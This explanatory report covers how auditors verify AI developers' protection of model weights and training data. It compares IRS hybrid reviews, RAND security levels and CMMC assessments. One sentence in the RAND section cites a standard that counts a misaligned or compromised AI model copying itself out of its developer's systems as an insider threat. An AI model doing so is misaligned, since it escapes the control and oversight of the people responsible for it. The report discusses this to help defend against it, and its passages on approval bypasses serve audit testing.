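# Remote, on-site and hybrid audits of AI developers' data security

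## What the audits protect and how an auditor reaches a finding

A data security audit of an AI developer is an independent check on whether the company protects its most sensitive files from theft and misuse. Auditors can work remotely through documents, calls and shared screens, visit the offices and data centres where the files are stored, or combine the two. They record their findings, which are documented failures to meet a requirement, usually with a risk rating and a deadline for repair. Such checks are routine in many industries but still rare in AI development. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

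### Weights, training data and their copies

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Sensitive training data is training data that is personal, confidential, licensed, hazardous or commercially secret. Auditors have to treat the two differently because they spread in different ways.

The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's limits and monitoring. The defender's main advantage is that a leading model's weights fill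 terabytes of storage, so moving them takes time and leaves traces. But RAND also warns against relying on the full file size, since a compressed copy with four bits per weight still performs decently, and for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities.

A developer needs several copies of its model to work. RAND considers five environments: the cluster that trains the model, the research systems where staff adjust and study it, the company's own internal use, the servers that answer outside customers, and the machines of any separate organisation that runs the model for itself. Backups add more copies, and an engineer's laptop can hold another if nothing prevents it. Many of these machines belong to a cloud provider, so the provider's staff and buildings also affect the model's security.

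Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. RAND gives this as a reason why training data is harder to secure than weights, and leaves it outside its analysis. Scraped public pages need little secrecy, but a licensed medical dataset must be kept confidential. The supplier who sold it still has the original, and a contractor who cleaned or labelled it may also have a copy. An audit confined to the developer's own systems will miss those copies.

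RAND counts 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Many have little to do with hacking, such as bribery, extortion, a job candidate trained and placed by a foreign intelligence service, a planted device, or an armed break-in. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds another kind of insider, a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. RAND warns that extra spending against one group of attacks does not make up for a gap in another, so an auditor who checks only what is easiest to see from a desk can miss gaps that leave the weights exposed.

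### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and governments a shared vocabulary. Each level is based on the attackers it should stop, and it includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who opened the weights; basic encryption |
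| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; blocks on stray copies or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central storage locations; several approvers for each full copy; sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
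| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

The middle column describes an outcome and the right-hand column describes measures a company can take. An auditor can directly check only the measures, because nobody can observe a foreign intelligence service failing. RAND acknowledges this gap and calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer's claim to be "at SL3" therefore means little to an auditor until someone breaks it down into specific measures. The requirements are also less clear at higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would hold against every attacker to believing that no system would seriously hinder a top state operation.

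The RAND follow-up *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five parallel levels for securing the techniques and know-how behind a model. It renames the original levels "weight security levels" to distinguish the two scales. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to achieve the top level, which RAND in 2024 considered out of reach.

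The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to something an auditor could use. It takes NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and states what a developer must add or change to reach SL5, starting with measures that need years of preparation, such as those involving buildings and chips. Version 0.1 leaves many questions open. It also names the company's own chief security officer or site security manager to accredit its facilities, so the accreditation would not provide independent proof.

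Outsiders mostly have to guess where developers stand on the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and noted that none of this was publicly stated.

### Place, depth, notice and duration

In a remote review, the auditor works from outside the premises, using documents, calls, shared screens, scans, logs or automated feeds. In an on-site review, the auditor visits the places where people hold or handle the data. A hybrid review is a single audit that does some tests remotely and others during a visit, with each informing the other. For example, if auditors notice an odd gap in a door log while working remotely, they can test that door during the visit.

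The terms "remote", "on-site" and "hybrid" describe where the auditor works, not how thorough the audit is. An on-site audit of a data centre might consist of a guided walk down a corridor and an hour reading policies.

The depth of an audit is how much the auditor may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible material into structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (system documentation, control designs), operational information (staff interviews, incident records) and technical information (logs, code, monitoring systems). Depth is largely separate from location. An auditor who visits the company but sees only a binder of policies has structural information, while one working from home with read-only access to the live log of who opened the model weights has technical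 information, which is deeper. Location can still limit depth, because companies may agree to show some material only on their own premises. Brundage and colleagues, whose AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit can support, suggest sharing certain information on site with part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor may then have to travel to read a document that could in principle have been emailed.

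How much notice an auditor gives need not depend on whether the audit is remote or on-site. An auditor can arrange a visit weeks ahead, or ask without warning to see a shared screen within the hour. A company with a month's warning can tidy up before either a remote review or a visit.

The duration of an audit matters because AI companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues think audits of logging, access control and similar systems keep their value longer than tests of a model's behaviour, since those systems change more slowly, but they too set out options ranging from yearly to continuous audits. A week-long site visit covers the systems only as they are that week, while a feed of access logs can be monitored remotely all year. In an embedded review, outsiders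 work inside a company for weeks or months with some of the access its staff have, but the length of the review alone does not show whether they inspected any servers in person.

The auditor's location determines whether they can check physical facts first-hand. RAND's SL3 measures include at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines. Someone with a phone camera can show a remote auditor two locked doors, but it is much harder for the auditor to establish that no unlocked route exists, because the person holding the camera chooses where to point it.

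### Examine, interview and test

Remote and on-site auditors gather evidence using the same three standard methods. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, describes them in SP 800-53A, its guide to checking the controls in its catalogue. A control is any technical, physical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect loss or misuse of data. Auditors examine things such as policies, configuration files and locks, interview people about how something operates, and test controls by exercising them under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. The US tax agency uses the same methods when it reviews how other bodies guard its data.

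Assessors should choose a method because it suits the question, not because it is convenient, according to *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, The Art of Service's commercial paraphrase of the guide. In remote work, reading documents is nearly always the convenient method, so assessors can be tempted to rely on it. The effort put into an assessment also varies. In a related guide for government contractors' systems, NIST describes rigour in terms of depth and coverage, which are roughly how closely the assessor examines each item and how many items they examine.

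A control can also fail at different stages. A company may write a flawed rule, write a good rule but never implement it, or implement it and let it lapse a few months later because an engineer needed an exception. Auditors therefore judge design, implementation and operation over time separately, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Two-person approval for copying weights is an example. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy individually. It also recommends that the company monitor and record the copying and allow no more than 20 people to do it. NIST's catalogue includes a general version called dual authorisation, in which a sensitive command runs only after two authorised people approve it. In the control text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*,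 NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

The auditor first reads the written policy to see what it counts as a "copy". If the rule covers only the full weights, one person's approval may be enough to export a compressed version or a quarter of the model. This is a design failure that the auditor can find without access to any system. The auditor then checks the configuration of the storage software to see whether the rule has been implemented. They can do this over a shared screen, provided that they pick the system and watch the query run. A screenshot prepared the day before is much weaker evidence.

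The auditor uses interviews to learn what the documents leave out. The auditor asks each approver, separately, what they check before agreeing. If an approver says he trusts the requester and just clicks, the control in practice depends on one person. The auditor also asks the on-call engineers what happens during an outage at three in the morning. Under the NIST text, organisations should consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response, so an emergency route is acceptable in itself, but one that is undocumented and leaves no record is a concern.

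The auditor then tests the control by having an engineer put a harmless dummy file under the same protection as the weights and ask to copy it with only one approval. The system should refuse and log the attempt. Attempts to get around the control are more revealing, such as having the same person approve from a second account, or having an administrator bypass the approval software by copying the file directly from the disk. RAND warns of similar bypasses in its rule on two-person approval of sensitive code, where a forced submission or direct file access can skip the check.

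All this shows that the control works today. To judge the past year, the auditor checks the records to confirm that two different authorised people approved each copy before it began. If there are many copies, the auditor checks a sample, but a small sample can easily miss violations. When a fraction *p* of copies skipped approval and the auditor checks *n* at random from a long list, the chance of missing every bad one is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 2% of copies bad and 25 checked, that is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. Checking 60 still leaves a chance of about 30%. A developer that really works at SL3 should make so few full copies that the auditor can check every recorded one, though some copies may never have been recorded.

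### Completeness

Completeness means that the list an auditor samples from includes everything it should, such as every copy of the weights. Suppose a developer provides a list of 40 servers that hold the weights, and the auditor picks ten and finds encryption, logging and two-person approval on each. That is decent evidence about the 40 servers, but no evidence about a forty-first that a researcher set up for an experiment and then forgot. Even checking all 40 would not help, because the forgotten server is not on the list.

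To fix this, the auditor also works in the other direction, choosing a machine from a rack in the server room, reading its serial number and looking for it on the list. Going from list to room shows whether the listed machines exist and have their protections, while going from room to list tests whether the list is complete. A single machine missing from the list proves it incomplete, but ten matches only make it more likely that the list is complete.

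In its SL2 measures, RAND assumes that an internal network may hold several untracked copies of the weights, for instance because researchers moved them to a separate server to use them. It asks the company either to block such copies or to search for them regularly. RAND also points out that a less secure extra copy can undermine the security of an otherwise comprehensively protected system.

A remote auditor can trace backwards too, but needs a starting point that does not come from whoever keeps the list. Cloud bills, purchase records for drives, a network scan or the log of decryption keys could provide one. Each of these sources is incomplete. For example, a scan cannot find an unplugged disk, and a cloud bill omits hardware that the company owns. An on-site auditor can find the disk in the server room, but not a copy in a rented data centre on another continent. The two kinds of search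 miss different things, which is probably the clearest argument for a hybrid review.

For training data, the natural place for an auditor to start is the company's spending. Every dataset the company paid for should appear in its data inventory, with a location and a responsible person, and the contract should say what the supplier or labelling firm may keep. This method doesn't work for know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Nobody can write a complete list of that, so the auditor has to fall back on checking who gets access to which project.

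If the serial number from the rack is missing from the list, the auditor needs more evidence before reporting a finding, because the machine may be empty or belong to another tenant of the building. The auditor examines its disks, interviews the person who installed it and tests whether any weights on it can be opened without a second approval. If they can, the auditor can write a finding that includes the requirement, the machine, the evidence, a risk rating and a deadline for the company to delete the copy or bring it under control.

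## The US tax agency's hybrid reviews of data safeguards

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, shares tax records with other government bodies. Its Office of Safeguards checks that they keep the records confidential and writes up its findings. The office has run hybrid reviews since 2021. Its published procedures set out which tests are done remotely and which on site, who does them, and what happens to an agency that fails.

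### Why the IRS reviews other agencies

State revenue departments, child support agencies, the Census Bureau and the FBI receive tax records from the IRS. Section 6103 of the US tax code allows this only for purposes that Congress has approved, and only if the recipients protect the records to the IRS's satisfaction. An official who illegally discloses a tax record commits a felony, and one who looks at it without authority commits a misdemeanour.

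The law protects "federal tax information", which covers tax returns, other information the IRS gathers about a person's taxes, and anything a recipient derives from either. For example, a state agency's letter to a taxpayer counts if the agency used a federal return to write it. Reviewers must therefore look for letters, printouts and extracts as well as the original file, much as an auditor of model weights must look for compressed and partial copies.

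The detailed requirements are in IRS Publication 1075, *Tax Information Security Guidelines For Federal, State and Local Agencies* (November 2021), which combines rules on buildings, paper and staff with computer controls from NIST's catalogue. The IRS posts its reviewers' test sheets online and encourages agencies to run the same tests themselves. Agencies therefore know exactly what the IRS expects, but they can also prepare for the particular tests its reviewers will use.

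An agency must file a security report at least 90 days before it expects its first data, and the IRS must approve the report before releasing anything. The agency then updates the report every year. The IRS reviews each recipient every three years, following the data from receipt through processing, transmission and storage to disposal. In July 2021, the IRS (2021) told agencies that it also routinely ran extra reviews outside this cycle, using a risk score that partly reflects how promptly an agency files its reports.

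Between reviews, the agencies are supposed to inspect their own headquarters, computer facilities, contractors and off-site storage every 18 months, and their local offices every three years. The inspectors should come from outside the unit that uses the data, and the agencies send the inspection reports to the IRS. Computer settings can change many times in three years, so for most of the cycle the IRS depends on what agencies report about themselves.

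### The hybrid design of July 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the office had to review agencies remotely. It then planned to return to site visits but keep part of the work remote. The IRS's *Looking Forward* (2021), a set of slides for a call with agencies, explains why. Reviewers had to examine more kinds of technology, in more depth and with more test cases, which strained the on-site schedule. A hybrid review would need fewer IRS staff on site and let reviewers start collecting data before the visit. The office expected these benefits but had not yet measured them, and it planned a pilot to test the changes and get feedback from participating agencies.

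| Time | Work | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the visit | Scoping call, which also tests whether the agency can connect and share its screens | Remote |
| 20 days before | The agency's administrators set up the scanning software and run trial scans | Remote |
| 1–2 weeks before | Opening conference and data-flow session, followed at once by scans and technical tests; reviewers read the physical security policies | Remote |
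| Visit week | Inspection of offices and data centres; technical tests that reviewers could not do remotely | On site |
| Thursday of the visit week | Closing conference, in most cases | On site |

The early calls save time later. The scanner is Nessus, a commercial program that checks machines for known weaknesses and unsafe settings. The scan shows very little if a firewall blocks it or the agency has given it the wrong login. A trial run at 20 days gives the administrators time to fix such problems before the real tests begin.

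The data-flow session comes just before the technical tests so that the reviewers know which machines matter. Agency staff explain where the tax data arrive, which systems they pass through and where they end up. If the staff leave out a system, the reviewers will probably not scan it, though they have another chance to notice it during the visit.

The 2021 plan assigned one disclosure enforcement specialist and one computer security reviewer to visit each agency's site. Disclosure specialists check buildings, paper records, staff procedures and contracts, while computer reviewers test the systems. Any additional computer reviewers worked from home. The plan assigned two disclosure specialists to data centres and other shared sites. Reviewers could check additional field offices in person or remotely. Managers could change these numbers to suit the size of the job.

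Most of the technical team could therefore stay at home. The agency had one technical person in the building, who could run the leftover tests and examine any unexpected machine found during the tour without waiting for a colleague to arrange remote access.

The Thursday closing could also change. If many items were still open, the reviewers would leave without issuing their preliminary findings. The IRS said the closing for large agencies might move to the following week and take place online.

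### What reviewers watch and what they visit

The IRS's *Safeguard Review Program* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual, describes the office's current procedure. It took effect in February 2025 and replaced a 2015 version. Preparation now starts about 120 days before the review. Reviewers ask for lists of the people with access to the data, read earlier findings and outside audits, and decide which buildings and systems to cover. They hold the scoping call 60 to 90 days before the review, but only after the agency under review has returned a form for it. Contractors and field offices may need separate, shorter calls.

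The reviewers also look up the IRS's own records of the type and volume of data it sent to the agency, and of which taxpayer transcripts state staff requested and printed. With these records, reviewers can check whether the agency's log is complete without relying on the agency to report gaps. For example, if the IRS sent 12 monthly files and the log lists 11, the reviewer can ask what happened to the missing file.

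During the technical tests, the computer reviewer must watch the settings and scans "to the greatest extent possible", for example by shared screen. This wording allows exceptions when live observation is impractical. Live observation guards against old or edited scans, but it does not prove that the server on the screen holds the tax records, or that the scan covers every server it should.

The manual is stricter about physical checks and requires on-site observation of the agency's operations. The disclosure specialist must tour the areas that handle or store tax data, including the data centre, even if the agency shares the centre or a contractor runs it. The team usually walks through the data centre on the first day. If several agencies in a state use the same centre, their specialists inspect it once, together.

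On the tour, the specialist looks at the outer perimeter, locks, keys, alarms, storage containers and disposal arrangements. They also compare the written procedures with what staff do. For example, a policy might require workers to lock printed returns in a cabinet every evening, but the cabinet might be too small to hold them all. A remote reviewer who only read the policy and checked the computer settings would miss this.

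On site, the specialist may also question people they meet from outside the agency's data team, such as security guards, custodians and other tenants of the building. A custodian may know, for example, that staff prop open a back door during deliveries. A remote reviewer could phone the custodian, but would first have to know about them and would probably need the agency to arrange the call.

The IRS has not made it entirely clear how these rules apply to fully remote reviews. Its 2021 guidelines allow such reviews but still require reviewers to observe actual operations. They list visual inspection as a remote technique, so a live video tour may be enough. The manual requires observation of *on-site* operations but also provides for corrective plans after remote reviews. It does not explain how a fully remote review can meet the observation requirement.

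Agencies also know months in advance that reviewers are coming, so a tidy office during the visit is weak evidence of how staff normally behave. Advance notice matters less for things that are harder to change or stage, such as a room's layout or a year of access logs.

If reviewers learn during the visit of more devices that hold tax data, they tell the team's chief so that the technical reviewers can test those too. They report critical problems to the chief immediately, and the chief meets the team every day to decide what to look at next. A hybrid review depends on this communication, because otherwise the remote technical reviewers will keep testing only the devices on the list they received before the visit.

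### Contractors, staff checks and unneeded data

Agencies often use contractors to run data centres, store backups or maintain software. An agency must notify the IRS at least 45 days before it gives a contractor access to tax data or moves the data to a cloud service. It must also inspect the contractor on site, send the IRS the latest findings each year and certify that the contractor follows the rules. The IRS reviewers compile their own list of contractors and check that each contract contains the required security terms.

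In its *Office Hours Calls* (December 2021), a set of questions and answers, the IRS told agencies that cloud providers do not need on-site inspections if they are authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving and monitoring cloud services. The IRS accepts FedRAMP's continuing monitoring in place of a separate visit. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly rely on a cloud provider's certificates, but would need to confirm that they cover the services and buildings that hold the weights.

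The reviews began to cover background checks on staff after criticism from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. In 2014, TIGTA found that the Office of Safeguards set no specific background-check requirements for people at recipient agencies and did not test the agencies' own policies during visits. TIGTA recommended that the IRS introduce requirements and check compliance on site.

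Under the 2025 manual, agencies must check a person's fingerprints, ask local police for records wherever the person has lived, worked or studied in the past five years, and confirm that the person may legally work in the United States. They must start these checks before giving a new employee or contractor access, and repeat them at least every five years. The disclosure specialist reads the policy and examines a sample of completed checks.

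The manual refers to a sample that the agency provides, so an agency can leave out an embarrassing file. For the local police check, a dated statement from an agency manager can replace the police record. A reviewer would learn more by picking names at random from the list of people with access and asking for their files. This could work over a shared screen, although a reviewer in the personnel office can more easily see whether a file is missing.

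Every review must also include a "need and use" check, in which the reviewer compares the data the agency receives with the data it uses. If the agency no longer needs some of the data, the reviewer tells the IRS officials who manage the exchange. An agency that has postponed a project may keep the data if it can reasonably expect to use them soon. The check improves security without new protections, because data the IRS doesn't send can't be stolen from the agency. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise check whether the developer still needs old model versions and datasets that nobody has opened for a year.

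### One file from receipt to destruction

This invented example shows how the checks fit together. Each year, a state revenue department receives a file of federal tax returns. It uses the file to find and write to residents who declared income to the IRS but not to the state. The department stores the file in a data centre shared with other state agencies, and a contractor keeps the backups at another site. Under the IRS's procedures, reviewers could divide the work like this.

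| Step | Remote work | On-site work |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Compare the department's log with the IRS's record of what it sent; check the transfer settings | See who can enter the room with the receiving computer |
| Storage | Watch a scan of the server; check encryption and access settings | Tour the shared data centre and inspect its locks and visitor log |
| Matching and letters | Read the access list; examine records of who opened the file | Watch caseworkers; look for printed letters on desks and in unlocked cabinets |
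| Backup | Read the contract and the department's latest inspection of the contractor; check the backup settings | Inspect the storage site, its keys and its containers |
| Destruction | Read the destruction log; check whether the file remains on any server or backup | Watch how staff handle paper and old disks that are awaiting destruction |

The remote checks work well while the data stay in one computer system, but much less well once a caseworker prints a letter. The system may record the print job, but it cannot show whether the paper went into an envelope, a locked cabinet or an open bin. The reviewer has to go to the office to see how staff handle printed documents.

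The handover to the contractor is another likely gap. The department may record sending 12 backup tapes while the storage company records receiving 11. Each log can look complete on its own, so the reviewer needs both, and ideally a count of the tapes on the shelf.

Destruction is the hardest step to confirm. The IRS requires agencies to keep tracking records for at least five years, so a reviewer on a three-year cycle can read the destruction log for the whole period since the last review. The log shows only that somebody recorded a tape's destruction. The reviewer can watch staff destroy another tape and search for leftover copies, but cannot observe the earlier destruction. The same limit applies when a developer claims to have deleted a copy of its model weights.

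### Findings, deadlines and sanctions

The reviewers present their preliminary findings at the closing conference. Each finding has one of four risk ratings, which determines how long the agency under review has to fix the problem. Counting from the conference, the agency has three months for critical findings, six for significant, nine for moderate and 12 for limited. The IRS rates a finding as critical when the weakness immediately harms the confidentiality and integrity of the data.

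Under the manual, the agency has five business days to submit a plan for dealing with critical findings. If it does not, the specialist sets another deadline two business days later, and after that the team's chief takes over. The 2021 guidelines give the agency seven days, which usually equals five business days.

The final report is due within 45 days of the closing conference, and the IRS issues it even if the agency disputes the findings. The report comes with a corrective action plan that lists the findings, and the agency must update the plan twice a year until the IRS accepts every correction. The agency has to send evidence that it has corrected critical and significant findings, but the IRS can accept its account of less serious ones without further verification.

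This follow-up can be slow. If the final report arrives within 60 days of the agency's next update date, the agency can skip that date and report at the following one. Its first regular update may then come about eight months after the final report, although it was due to fix critical findings within three months of the closing conference. The IRS will have seen a plan for those fixes much earlier, but it may not yet have proof that the agency made them.

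The follow-up also relies mainly on documents. A new scan can be good evidence that a computer setting has been fixed, but the IRS may have only a photograph or an invoice as evidence that a broken lock has been repaired until the next visit. When the next review ends, the specialist closes all remaining findings from the previous one, so an old problem stays on the list only if the new reviewers find it again.

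If an agency does not cooperate, the IRS can stop sending it data. The manual tells reviewers to start this process if an agency:

- keeps disclosing data without authority;
- refuses a review or the use of automated testing tools;
- does not repair its critical findings;
- has critical problems so serious or so numerous that it cannot protect the data.

IRS reviewers first try to persuade the agency under review to fix the problem. If that fails, the IRS sends a warning letter and gives the agency 30 days to respond, and the agency can appeal. The IRS can stop sending data immediately if waiting would impair federal tax administration. It can also stop only some of the data, for instance by withholding electronic files but still sending paper if the problem is in the agency's computers.

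The right to insist on automated tools is especially important in remote audits, because an auditor without it may have to accept whatever results the organisation chooses to send. An agency that refuses an IRS scan risks losing access to the tax data.

### What is known about the results

TIGTA's 2014 audit found a serious gap in the reviews. The Office of Safeguards visited agencies only after they had received tax data, partly because its manual did not require an on-site check beforehand. The current manual still relies mainly on documents before data is released. The IRS may review a new agency before releasing data if the agency has not supplied all the required evidence, but otherwise it schedules the first review later, according to risk. An agency can therefore hold tax data for some time before anyone from the IRS sees its offices. Another TIGTA audit, published in August 2024,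 examined whether the office was overseeing state agencies adequately (TIGTA, 2024).

There appears to be no published comparison of what the IRS finds through remote, on-site and hybrid reviews. The 2021 slides and the 2025 manual contain no counts of findings by type of review. Outsiders would struggle to make the comparison, because the IRS treats review reports as its property and agencies may not release them without its permission. The IRS's claim that hybrid reviews are more efficient is plausible, since its staff spend less time on site, but it does not show whether hybrid reviews miss more problems.

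Simple counts of findings could also mislead, because the IRS considers several factors when it chooses the type of review. If it sends its largest teams on site to the agencies with the worst records, on-site reviews will produce more findings even if they are no better at detecting problems. A fair test would have two teams review the same agencies separately, one remotely and one on site, and compare what each missed.

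A 2026 draft of the IRS's *Publication 1075* would change how hybrid reviews work. The 2021 edition mentions hybrid reviews but describes only the on-site and remote kinds. In the draft, computer reviewers test the reviewed agency's systems remotely, and disclosure specialists visit the following week. The draft's definition drops the computer reviewer whom the 2021 slides included in the visiting team. The draft also moves the data-flow discussion to the earlier scoping call, so reviewers would know sooner where the data go.

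Because the computer testing is finished before the visit, the disclosure specialists can follow up on anything odd that the technical team found. But if they discover an unlisted server on the tour, the computer reviewers will have already done their main work, and there may be nobody on site who can test it. The team would then have to reopen the remote testing or leave the matter unfinished at the closing. An AI auditor who copied this order would need to set aside some time for technical testing after the visit.

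The draft also explicitly requires evidence that critical and significant findings have been fixed, and it drops the 2021 statement that the office will report critical findings to TIGTA. It adds a section on using federal tax information in AI systems. The changes would take effect six months after the IRS publishes the final version.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The IRS can enforce its reviews because it supplies the data. A state revenue department that refuses an inspection may lose IRS records it needs to collect taxes. An AI developer creates its own model weights, so no supplier can withhold them. An auditor hired by the developer can copy the IRS's calls, scans and tours, record a critical finding and set a deadline, but cannot make the developer meet it unless a contract or a law provides some penalty.

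The threat of suspension also works partly because tax data go out of date, and an agency that loses access this year will not receive next year's returns. Model weights do not need to be renewed in this way, so a thief who has copied them once can keep using them. Even for tax data, suspension stops only new deliveries, and the agency still has its old files. When an agency gives up its data voluntarily, the IRS addresses this problem by keeping the agency under review until it certifies that it has destroyed everything.

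The IRS also has its own record of the data it sent, while an auditor of an AI developer has no outside record of how many copies of the weights exist. Cloud bills and purchase records are only a partial substitute, since a machine may hold one copy, several or none.

The two kinds of audit also cover different threats. Publication 1075 deals with problems such as lost laptops, misdirected emails, employees who sell records, and hackers. A developer with a leading model may have to resist a foreign intelligence service. Good results on a review like the IRS's would be useful evidence of ordinary security, roughly at RAND's lower levels, but little evidence of protection against a state.

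At the highest security levels, the remote part of a hybrid review becomes a security problem itself. The IRS asks agencies to share their screens and run a scanner on their systems. RAND's top security level calls for a completely isolated network, and a live connection to an auditor's home office would break that isolation. An auditor would therefore have to do on site many of the technical tests that the IRS does remotely.

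The comparison is closest for licensed training data. A hospital that supplies medical records to an AI developer knows what it sent. It can write inspections into the contract, ask whether the developer still needs the records, and stop further deliveries if the protections fail. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as derived data. The IRS protects everything an agency makes from a tax return, but a hospital and a developer might well disagree about whether the same rule covers a model trained on medical records.

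## Defence-contractor and payment-card assessments

The IRS mostly tests computers remotely and inspects buildings in person. Two other regimes decide separately for each security control whether an assessor needs to visit. The US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that hold sensitive military information, and the payment-card industry's rules cover businesses that handle card data. The CMMC procedure lists the items that normally need a visit and allows more freedom over the rest. Under the card rules, assessors should visit unless they can justify not doing so.

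### Who assesses defence contractors

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, gives contractors drawings, specifications and other material that is not secret but still needs protection, officially termed "controlled unclassified information". CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a company with only routine contract information must meet 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, a company with controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, NIST's security standard for contractors' systems. Level 3, according to SecurityWeek, protects the most critical of this information against advanced and persistent attackers.

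NIST's companion guide, SP 800-171A, splits the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives, statements that an assessor can find true or false. For example, the requirement on visitors has two objectives, that staff escort visitors and that staff monitor what visitors do. A contractor must satisfy all of a requirement's objectives to meet it. Assessors examine, interview and test, like the other auditors described so far.

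The Department planned for contractors' own staff to assess Level 1 and some Level 2 contracts. For other Level 2 contracts, the contractor would hire a private firm accredited by the Cyber AB, a nonprofit. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a government team, would assess Level 3.

Most of this plan is now on hold. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, relied on self-assessments. Phase 2 would have introduced outside assessments a year later, but the Department suspended it on 13 July 2026. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's timeline, lists the official reasons as cost and a shortage of assessors. According to government figures, outside certification cost about $593,800 and a self-assessment $388,600. There were roughly 100 approved firms for more than 120,000 small businesses. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked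 in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a binding memo on 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in late October. Phase 2 was still paused when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. For now, the Department of War relies on self-assessments and a few assessments by government teams. The rules on visits described below therefore apply only when a contractor chooses an outside assessment or a customer insists on one. Outside assessments still take place, and the Cyber AB (2026) counts about 2,000 Level 2 certifications since early 2025.

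A self-assessment can be badly wrong. Logzone, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a nearly perfect score. Government assessors scored it at −170, on a scale from −203 to 110, and in June 2026 the company paid $507,144 to settle allegations of false claims. One bad case that reached the Justice Department is weak evidence about the typical contractor. But the Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessments were also less rigorous than the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because security staff who report a fault to their managers may be reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessments, but this admission reflects badly on it.

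### Which objectives need a visit

Accredited firms must follow the Cyber AB's CMMC Assessment Process. The current edition appears to be version 2.0, covered in Roza's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Assessment Process Version 2.0 December 2024* (2024). The Cyber AB planned an update for December 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025), but it is unclear whether one appeared.

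The assessor first reads the contractor's security plan, confirms which systems and places are in scope, and judges whether the contractor is ready. During this planning, the assessor and the contractor also decide which objectives need an on-site visit. Testing follows, with a daily meeting to discuss progress. The assessor then has the results checked for quality, presents them and issues a certificate.

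The procedure names 18 of the 320 objectives (about 6%) that assessors should normally check on site, according to *The Misconception About Virtual CMMC Assessments* by MAD Security, a firm that prepares contractors for assessment. Most concern locks, keys, visitors, and the storage and labelling of paper and drives. The list also includes control over maintenance staff, physical limits on who can change a system, and whether devices such as conference cameras show when they are on.

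These 18 objectives belong to only nine of the 110 requirements. Pivot Point Security (2024) describes an earlier version of the procedure that named 15 whole requirements for in-person checks, so the list seems to have become shorter and more precise. Working with objectives lets an assessor check part of a requirement remotely and the rest in person. For the requirement to limit physical access, for example, the contractor can email the list of people who may enter, and the assessor then visits to see whether the building keeps everyone else away from the systems and equipment.

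A contractor may avoid some or all of the visit if it keeps everything in an approved cloud service or has no equipment of its own in scope. The assessor must still check the objectives another way.

The physical tests can be very simple. The Net Effect (2021), a blog that followed the programme's early days, reports that one speaker gave "leaning against a door" as an example. Leaning on a door shows whether it opens, which a photograph of its lock cannot show. The table lists the main requirements that depend on physical evidence and what a remote assessor would miss.

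| Requirement | Why a document is weaker | Why a camera is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Escort visitors | The log names an escort, but the escort may have left the visitor alone | Staff know the assessor is watching, and no real visitor may arrive during the call |
| Control locks and keys | The register omits keys that somebody copied without permission | The assessor sees a closed door but cannot push it or look for another way in |
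| Store paper and drives securely | The inventory gives the place where a drive should be | The person with the camera can avoid an open cabinet or an untidy shelf |
| Destroy old media | The certificate is the shredding firm's own account | The assessor may not be able to tell which drive went into the machine |
| Protect data at alternative work sites, such as homes | A signed policy shows that the employee agreed to the rules | An employee can clear a desk for the length of the call |

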